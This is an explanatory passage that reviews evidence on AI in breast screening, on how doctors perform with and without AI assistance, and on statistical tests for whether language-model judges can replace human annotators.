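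An interval cancer is not always a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and could see signs of cancer in only 31%. In a smaller review of 46 cases, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists classed 17% as clear misses and 41% as truly negative, with the rest in between. This matters less in a large randomised trial, because cancers that were invisible at screening should be about equally common in both groups.

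Researchers can also credit an AI with finding a cancer it did not locate. The Google system flagged 27% of the women in the London study who later had interval cancers, but it marked the right spot in only 16%. A flag in the wrong place might still lead doctors to the cancer by luck, or it might lead them to examine healthy tissue and send the woman home.

Some of the cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm. In PRAIM, AI-supported screening found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and 0.6 of that was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Only some of these turn into invasive cancer. Detecting the rest still raises an AI's count of cancers found, even if it leads only to unnecessary treatment. The number of interval cancers is a better measure, because it falls only if screening finds cancers that would otherwise have appeared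 soon afterwards. PRAIM did not report this number, and the fall in MASAI was too small to rule out chance.

Waiting for later cancers to appear also takes years. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. AI software can change in that time. The vendor updated the PRAIM software ten times during that study. A programme that buys an AI based on a completed trial may well be using a different version than the trial tested.

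### Trials in Norway and Britain

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes two randomised trials. The first began recruiting in November 2024 and aims for about 140,000 women. One radiologist reads the mammograms that the AI rates low-risk, and two read the rest. The radiologists do not see the AI's results until they discuss a suspicious case. The second trial is for about 40,000 women. One radiologist will read medium-risk mammograms as well as low-risk ones, and will see the AI's results from the start. Comparing the trials may hint at whether it is better to hide the AI's results at first, but it cannot settle the question because the trials also involve different hospitals and different rules for double reading.

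Britain's EDITH trial began in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that at least one radiologist will still read every mammogram. If the trial succeeds, some mammograms may need only one radiologist. The National Health Service says it will make that change only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as the current system.

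## Doctors with AI and the finding that AI alone scores higher

In the large screening trials, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Elsewhere in medicine, several experiments have found that AI alone scores higher than doctors who use it, which suggests that doctors may make its answers worse. Some experts have concluded that AI should handle certain cases without a doctor. The evidence supports this for some narrow tasks but doesn't support removing doctors in general, because most of the experiments used written cases or old images, and in some newer trials doctors with AI did about as well as AI alone.

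### Radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and at other times they also saw the AI's estimated probability of each abnormality, the patient's clinical history, or both. For the ground truth, an abnormality counted as present if five chest specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%.

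The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

The average effect was flat, but the AI's predictions helped when they gave high confidence that an abnormality was absent and did harm when they were uncertain.

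The AI dates from 2019, so a current system would probably beat more of the radiologists. Accuracy here means only agreement with the five specialists, though Agarwal and colleagues got similar results when they defined the correct answers in other ways.

### Counting the same evidence twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading:

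log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The "own odds" are the odds of disease the radiologist gives before seeing the AI's prediction. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly that prediction points towards disease. Someone who weighs evidence perfectly has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (b was smaller than d), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read.

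Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and the radiologist and the AI each put the probability at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If their opinions were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow, the AI adds no information and the probability is still 80%. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight but treats it as independent arrives at 4 × √4, or 8 to 1, which is 89%. That is too high, even though the radiologist underweights the AI.

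Agarwal and colleagues show that a doctor whose only mistake is automation neglect, giving the AI too little weight, still makes better decisions with the AI than without it. The double counting can do harm, and in 22.5% of readings it would push the radiologist in the wrong direction. For example, a prediction of 40% looks like a warning if the disease is rare. But if the X-ray already looks very suspicious to the radiologist, 40% may be lower than expected and therefore a reason for doubt.

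The radiologists knew things that the AI didn't, and removing them would lose that information. An ideal combination of a radiologist's unaided reading and the AI's prediction would have beaten 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should decide each case, using airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) as their main example. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If it cost enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. So the experiment is evidence against having radiologists read with this AI, but it supports keeping them for about half of cases when a missed diagnosis is serious.

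### A chatbot and 50 doctors

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. Graders who did not know who had written each answer awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

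The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The scoring may have favoured GPT-4 somewhat, since it can fill in every part of an answer in seconds and the doctors were short of time.

The doctors also had little practice with chatbots. Only 8 of the 50 used one every week, and 14 had used one once or never. The researchers had refined the prompt they gave GPT-4, while the doctors wrote their own questions, so the doctors may never have seen answers as good as the ones that scored 92%.

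The trial shows that access to a chatbot did not help these doctors much. Nobody showed them the AI's finished answer and asked them to correct it, so the trial is not evidence that doctors who review a good answer make it worse.

### Newer trials with chatbots

*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, came closer to testing human review. A customised version of GPT-4 gave an opinion on each case, then compared it with the doctor's and pointed out where they differed. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion before they did, 82% when it gave its opinion after, and 75% when they had only ordinary references. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the doctors who used it could be due to chance.

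Doctors also benefited in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which tested 92 of them on treatment decisions with no clear right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

People with less expertise seem to gain the most from AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. A specialist who gains nothing from the AI may still catch its mistakes, so this result doesn't support using either one alone.

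### When combining people and AI helps

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

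The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). When the person was better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). One of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks:

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
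| People with AI | 69% | 90% |

People did little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and they probably couldn't tell when the AI was wrong either. Removing them from that task would have raised accuracy from 69% to 73%. The AI was also 73% accurate on the bird task, but people and AI together reached 90%, so removing people there would have lowered accuracy.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found similar results. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 results because few experiments had tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples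 of their work.

Comparing a team with the better of its two members is a demanding test, because a hospital has to choose between them before it has the results that show which was better. Picking the higher of two measured scores also favours whichever member was lucky, so a team that is exactly as good as its better member will tend to look slightly worse. This bias probably explains only a small part of the losses, but it is a reason not to read too much into a small loss.

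In the newer data, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments may explain the result.

### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice

Doctors can make two opposite mistakes with AI, automation bias and automation neglect. Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's coauthors, told Radiology Today that radiologists make both.

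In the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) presented some deliberately wrong ratings as the AI's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports the results by readers' level of experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel.

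| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly after a right suggestion | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Mammograms rated correctly after a wrong suggestion | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Falsely flagged brain scans rated normal without AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| Falsely flagged brain scans rated normal with AI | 23% | 47% | 63% |

Experience protected readers in both experiments, but only the aneurysm study found that it protected them completely. Each percentage in that study comes from 30 readings, so this difference between the studies may mean little. The gap in the mammogram results also overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions must have kept some readers from making mistakes.

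Researchers can also overcount automation bias by including mistakes that people would have made without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) may have included some of these, because it counted every trainee answer that matched the AI's wrong one as automation bias.

Experiments may also exaggerate how often doctors copy AI in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) studied real patients who used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The doctors' notes were statistically indistinguishable from notes on patients who had not used it, which suggests the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. They may also have paid the chatbot little attention.

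### Radiologists who came to agree with the AI

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

Radiologists who start to agree with the AI more often may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Their agreement score would improve in both cases. Suppose 12 of every 100 flags for clots are false alarms. Radiologists who reject exactly those 12 make no mistakes on the flags, but they have the same 12% rejection rate as radiologists who dangerously reject 12 real clots.

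The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. The unchanged mortality is reassuring, but accuracy could have fallen somewhat without affecting it, because many missed or wrongly diagnosed clots would not lead to a death. To find out, the hospital would need independent experts to check a random sample of the scans, as with insurance denials.

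### Whether doctors lose their skills

A doctor who relies on AI may gradually lose the skill needed to check it, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in industrial automation in 1983. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported signs of this in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI for some colonoscopies. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, but in only 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, The Hospitalist reports.

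The study compared two periods, so something besides the use of AI may have changed between them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired.

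A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
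| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in polyp detection in either group. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69, so a loss that large looks unlikely here, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

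Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in unaided performance may disappear once doctors stop using AI. It would still matter in a hospital that uses AI every day and relies on its doctors to notice when the AI fails.

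AI might help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

### From a higher score to removing the doctor

Most of the chatbot trials began after a clinician had done much of the work. Someone had already interviewed and examined the patients in Goh's cases, decided which facts mattered and written them down. Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not justify diagnosis by AI without a doctor's oversight.

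Real patients give less tidy accounts. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) tested six models on simulated conversations. The models did about as well in ordinary conversations as on written cases, but much worse when the patient's account was biased. An MIT study described in Gilbert + Tobin's *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis* found that typos, extra spaces and tone could significantly lower a model's clinical accuracy.

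Some evidence from real patients favours AI. Lindell's *Can AI Outperform Human Doctors?* covers a 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1-preview diagnosed 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital more accurately than the doctors it was compared with. Newer models are much stronger. But o1-preview worked from the patients' records, so it depended on what the hospital's staff had noticed and recorded.

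An average score can also hide rare, severe errors. In an invented example, doctors with AI make 100 minor mistakes and 2 fatal ones in 1,000 cases, while the AI alone makes 50 minor mistakes and 5 fatal ones. The AI alone scores better, with 55 mistakes against 102. But if one fatal mistake counts as 100 minor ones, the total harm is 550 for the AI alone and 300 for the doctors with AI.

Small trials such as Goh's, which had six cases, can't measure how often an AI makes rare, severe mistakes. If an AI makes no severe mistakes in 300 cases, its true rate could still be as high as 1% (the usual 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a severe mistake.

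Doctors may be at least as likely as an AI to make severe errors, and an AI that doesn't get tired could prevent many of them. A hospital can find out only by counting the severe errors that each makes and the ones that doctors catch.

### Dividing the cases between doctors and AI

Rajpurkar and the physician-scientist Eric Topol have done much to publicise the finding that AI alone can outperform doctors who use it. In a February 2025 essay quoted in gutsandgrowth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), they wrote that simply giving doctors AI tools and expecting improvement "doesn't work".

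RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the researchers' proposal for radiology, which keeps doctors and offers three ways to split the work between them and AI. The AI can prepare a case before the radiologist interprets it, or the radiologist can interpret it first and leave the report to the AI. Hospitals can also divide the cases, with AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others, and both working on the rest. Rajpurkar says current evidence favours neither AI assistance on every case nor complete automation.

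This proposal fits Agarwal's results well, but it needs a reliable way to sort the cases. If the AI keeps every case it is confident about, nobody will catch its confident mistakes. Radiologists in the German screening study found 20 cancers in mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. A hospital could estimate how many such mistakes the AI makes by having radiologists read a random sample of the cases it keeps, without seeing its answers.

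An August 2026 article in Medical Economics argues that within a few years AI could provide better care than doctors can, whether or not the doctors use AI, and that doctors who oversee it might make care worse. That may happen for some kinds of care, but the trials so far have mostly measured diagnosis and planning on written cases.

Critics reply that a doctor's job includes more than the experiments measure. *AI and Radiology's Evolving Clinical Role* points out that radiologists also advise other doctors and work with them on patient care. That work is a good reason to keep radiologists in hospitals, but it doesn't show that they need to read every X-ray.

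The harm from doctors' errors is a strong reason for change. Topol (2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year.

### Where regulators allow AI to work alone

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,600 medical devices that use AI, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Agarwal and colleagues note that approved tools typically support a clinician's decision rather than make it.

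One exception is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018. It examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. In its main trial, with 819 patients, it detected 87% of those with the condition and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. The trial checked its results against specialists' readings of more detailed images than the AI received, so it tested more than agreement with an ordinary reader. The task is narrow, and patients with a positive result go on to see an eye doctor.

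In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which can report chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug. Renewing a prescription is a much smaller step than choosing a new treatment, though the AI still has to notice when a patient should stop taking the drug.

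Chatbots that can discuss almost any symptom are harder to regulate because no trial can cover everything they might do. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before and after they reach the market. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that one idea is to make some of them demonstrate competence in clinical tasks, much as clinicians must. Such a test would be useful, but it could repeat the weakness of the chatbot trials if it relied on tidy written cases. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

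Some products may not have to wait for new rules. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that the government is letting medical AI reach patients before its makers have proved it is safe. If so, good monitoring after release will matter even more, especially for mistakes too rare to show up in a trial.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors are lobbying the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. Their case is strongest when the AI acts alone, because no doctor has a chance to prevent a mistake.

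## Language models that replace human raters

AI developers have long treated the judgments of human raters as the ground truth for which of two chatbot answers is more helpful, because there is no independent way to check. In mammography, by comparison, a biopsy can eventually show whether a radiologist or an AI was right. Language models now make many of the judgments that human raters used to make. Researchers often justify the switch by showing that a model agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model that always gives the most common answer will pass whether the people who disagree with it are careless or simply hold a different view.

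### How ratings train and test AI models

To train a chatbot, developers show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use ratings to test finished models, for instance by having raters compare a new chatbot's answers with an old one's.

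A moderator's mistake usually affects one post. A mistake that many raters share can affect every answer the chatbot gives.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers began to use LLM judges, large language models that grade or label outputs in place of human raters. An early example was Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic published in 2022. A chatbot criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of written principles. A model then used the same principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replaced human ratings of which answer was less harmful. People still wrote the principles and rated helpfulness.

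*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLM judges with people. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions for chatbots, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 and human experts compared pairs of answers to these questions and chose the better one in each pair. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

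Researchers still rely on this comparison. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) concludes that its LLM judge agrees with human raters about as often as they agree with each other (86.7% versus 88.9% of the time). *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between LLM judges and human experts across ten studies. These are good scores, but they don't show why people sometimes disagreed with the model.

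### Why a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a post is offensive, and two randomly chosen people agree 68% of the time. A model that always gives the more common answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, so it looks like a better rater than the people.

Random mistakes could produce these numbers. If every question has a right answer and each person gives it 80% of the time, two people are both right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree 68% of the time.

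Settled differences of opinion could also produce them. If nobody makes mistakes but 20% of people hold a different view from the rest, two randomly chosen people both hold the majority view 64% of the time and both hold the minority view 4% of the time.

| | Random mistakes | Settled views |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree with each other | 68% | 68% |
| The model agrees with a randomly chosen person | 80% | 80% |
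| A person gives the same answer when asked again | 68% | 100% |

If the disagreement comes from random mistakes, the model is an excellent replacement, since it is always right and each person is wrong a fifth of the time. If it comes from settled views, there are no mistakes to correct, and using the model only removes the opinions of a fifth of people from the ratings.

The model's lead is a matter of arithmetic. If a share *p* of people give the common answer, the model agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability *p*, and two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The difference is

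(2p − 1)(1 − p)

This is above zero whenever *p* is between 50% and 100%. So a model that gives the common answer agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, unless they are unanimous or evenly split. When two people agree 81% of the time, as the MT-Bench experts did, such a model could reach about 89%. GPT-4 reached 85%, which is between the two.

Comparing a model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other shows almost nothing when nearly every answer is the same. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked annotations that a language model had produced. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time, which the paper treats as support for the model. But the experts' kappa was only 0.067, because they marked almost everything as correct. Their kappa and rate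 of agreement with each other imply that each expert marked about 4% of the items as wrong, so a judge that called every item correct without checking would have agreed with each expert about 96% of the time.

A model can also agree with some raters more than others, which an average hides. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two people coded 100 AI responses and agreed on 76% of them. A panel of LLM judges agreed with one person on 76% of the responses and with the other on 90%. One of the two people had expertise in safety and compliance. If the panel disagreed more often with that person, the result is a reason to distrust the panel.

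### Asking the same people twice

Researchers can distinguish random mistakes from settled views by asking the same people the same questions a few weeks later, without showing them their earlier answers. In the example, people with settled views give the same answers every time, while people who make random mistakes match their own earlier answers only 68% of the time, no more often than they match another person's.

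Measuring the model's agreement with each person is enough if the same people always dissent, because the model will then agree with some people 100% of the time and with others never. But different people may hold the minority view on different questions. The model could then agree with each person 80% of the time, as it would if they made random mistakes, and the only way to tell the difference would be to have the same people label the same questions again.

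Real data will usually contain both slips and real disagreement. Suppose people match their own earlier answers 90% of the time. If slips are random, each person slips on about 5% of answers, since two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip (2 × 0.053 × 0.947 ≈ 0.10). Without any slips, about 16% of people would still dissent on a typical question, instead of 20%, and two people would agree about 72% of the time, up from 68%. Even careful raters would still disagree a good deal, so replacing them with a perfectly consistent model would remove much real disagreement along with the error.

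Asking people to label the same item again can make their views look more settled than they are, because they may remember their earlier answers. Someone who has misunderstood the instructions will also make the same mistake each time, so researchers have to ask people for their reasons to detect the misunderstanding.

Human raters sometimes appear to disagree only because they mistyped. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied AI agents that asked their users unnecessary questions. An automated rule decided when a supervisor should have stepped in, and people checked its verdicts. On a set of 60 episodes, one annotator's kappa with the rule was 0.791. The annotator had pressed "n" instead of "y" by mistake three times, and correcting these errors raised kappa to 0.921.

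Those three keystrokes changed raw agreement by only five percentage points, but many people would see that as the difference between a fairly good rater and an excellent one. A language model has the advantage of not pressing the wrong key, but a screen that asks the annotator to confirm each verdict would also help. Zavattari and colleagues published both figures, as researchers should. If a team rechecks only the verdicts that disagree with the machine, its corrections can only raise agreement, because mistakes that match the machine's verdicts stay in the data.

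### The Alternative Annotator Test

Researchers who compare two agreement rates must decide for themselves how close the rates need to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can replace human raters. It requires at least three people to label the same set of roughly 50 to 100 items.

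The researchers set one person's labels aside and compare both that person and the model with everyone else. Suppose they set Ana's labels aside, and three of the four other people who labelled a post called it offensive. If the model also called it offensive but Ana called it harmless, the model matches three people and Ana matches one, so the model does better on this post. When the model and Ana match equally many people, the post counts in favour of both.

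Across all the items, this gives the share on which the model did at least as well as Ana and the share on which Ana did at least as well as the model. The model beats Ana if

model's share > Ana's share − ε

by more than chance would explain. The margin ε reflects the fact that human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With a margin of 0.2, a model that did at least as well on 75% of items could beat an expert who did at least as well on 90%. The margin is therefore a decision about money as much as about quality, and it is most generous to the model when the people are experts.

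The researchers repeat this for each person and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten data sets, and at least one model passed with some kind of prompt on every set except the one from MT-Bench. There, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority answer 68% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other (66%), but it beat none of the three experts in the main test. This doesn't show that GPT-4o was a worse rater. Any model has trouble passing when people disagree a lot, because it's hard to tell who matches the others better, and each expert had rated only about 82 items. But it does show that the comparison behind the 2023 result is far from proving that a model can replace people.

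The results also varied within a single task. On pictures of skin lesions, all the tested models passed for features involving colour but struggled to judge asymmetry and irregular borders. When models rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, all passed on sensitivity but all failed on four of the ten aspects.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible judge by this measure always gives the majority answer and does at least as well as every person on every item. In the example with 68% and 80% agreement, the model that gives the common answer would therefore get a perfect score whether the dissenters made random mistakes or held settled views.

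### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test works only if the same people label all the items, but many projects have hundreds of raters who each label a few. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a version of the test that drops this requirement.

1. Draw a random sample of the labelled items, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once.
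2. For each item, pick three human labels at random. These make up the all-human panel.
3. Replace one of the three labels with the model's. This gives the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, for both panels.
5. Subtract the human panel's alpha from the mixed panel's and add a margin.
6. Repeat the whole procedure 300 times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

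The quantity in step 5 is

(Rₘ − Rₕ) + c × (k₀ / k) × (1 − Rₕ)

Rₕ is the alpha of the all-human panel and Rₘ that of the mixed panel. The panel has *k* labels per item, and k₀ is the panel size for which the researchers chose *c*. In their tests on real data, Omar and colleagues used panels of three labels, so the fraction is 1. They set *c* at 0.1, which allows the model to increase disagreement by up to 10%. If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to about 0.56. If the human alpha is 0.20, the margin doubles to 0.08, so the test is more lenient when people disagree more.

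Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and data set passed (35%). When each judge used its best prompt, 95 passed (47%). The higher figure is probably slightly inflated, because a judge that tries up to five prompts has several chances to pass by luck.

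These rates also depend on which models the researchers included. Eleven of the 18 were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful, passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 data sets, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. The data set mattered more than the model. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a data set about loneliness, where the human panel's alpha was 0.90 and replacing one label with a model's lowered it to 0.61 at best.

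There is good evidence that the test works when each item has one right answer. In simulations with 200 items, it accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. One of the real data sets, a collection of small photographs, came with known answers. On that set, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

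The test can't separate random mistakes from settled views, because it ignores who gave which label. In the example, suppose "yes" and "no" are each the common answer half the time. Replacing one of the three people with the model then raises average agreement within the panel from 68% to 76%, and alpha from 0.36 to 0.52. The model passes easily, with the same score whether the people's disagreements are random mistakes or settled views.

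This matters because most of the passes with the standard prompt, 49 of 71, raised the panel's alpha. Omar and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model is a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. That is reasonable for photographs of cats and trucks, but for irony or moral judgments, a rise in agreement may only mean that the model sides with the majority more reliably than a person does.

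### When disagreement is the thing to measure

Omar and colleagues designed the test for projects that need one answer per item, based on the judgment people share. They acknowledge that when researchers want to study disagreement, forcing high agreement may remove the variation they want to measure.

Other researchers had made that case years earlier. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that the idea of one correct label for every item is a myth. In their view, disagreement often shows that a sentence is ambiguous or doesn't fit the categories, so researchers should collect labels from many people and keep the disagreement. Barbara Plank, in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), used the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible answers, as distinct from errors. She argued that this variation matters when researchers collect data,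 train models and evaluate them.

If 80% of people find a joke harmless and 20% find it offensive, a researcher may want to know that split. A consistent model is badly suited to providing it, because it might answer "harmless" nearly every time in a hundred runs. To represent people well, the model would have to report the split or vary its answers in the right proportions. Omar and colleagues leave a test of that ability to future work.

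They do offer two stricter versions of their test. One rejects a model if it lowers agreement or raises it too much. He and colleagues had already taken this approach in 2025 with their Statistical Turing Test, which checks whether a model can replace a person without noticeably changing the group's agreement either way. Their model passed on film ratings but failed on fact-checking political statements.

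The other version runs the test separately for each group of people. Omar and colleagues tried it on conversations that people of different ages, races, genders and levels of education had rated for safety. Four models passed when the test drew labels from everyone, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three, including the much more powerful Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latino raters. A company that checked only the overall result would have missed these failures. They may partly reflect chance, because passing all 13 tests is hard and the three models were tested against the same Latino raters' labels.

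In a simulation with a larger and a smaller group, a model that followed the larger group usually passed the ordinary test. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. So a developer who picks whichever model passes will tend to pick one that shares the larger group's view.

Neither version can detect mistakes that the model shares with people. When human agreement is very low, with an alpha below 0.1, a model that answers at random can pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

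### How consistent language models are

The study of tweets by Reiter and colleagues showed that a model usually gives the same label when it is given the same item again, but less reliably if the set-up changes. Omar and colleagues found that the prompt also affects whether a judge passes their test. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 53% of data sets with a majority vote over three prompts and on 29% with only the step-by-step prompt. Across all the judges, choosing the best prompt turned a fail into a pass in 24 of the 201 combinations, and a team that tries only one prompt won't know whether another would have changed its result.

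Different models can also disagree with each other about as much as people do. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models rate chatbot responses to users with signs of psychosis. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from a kappa of 0.51 to 0.70. A majority vote of the three had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, no better than Gemini alone at 0.75. An organisation that switches models may get noticeably different labels, even if each model is very consistent with itself.

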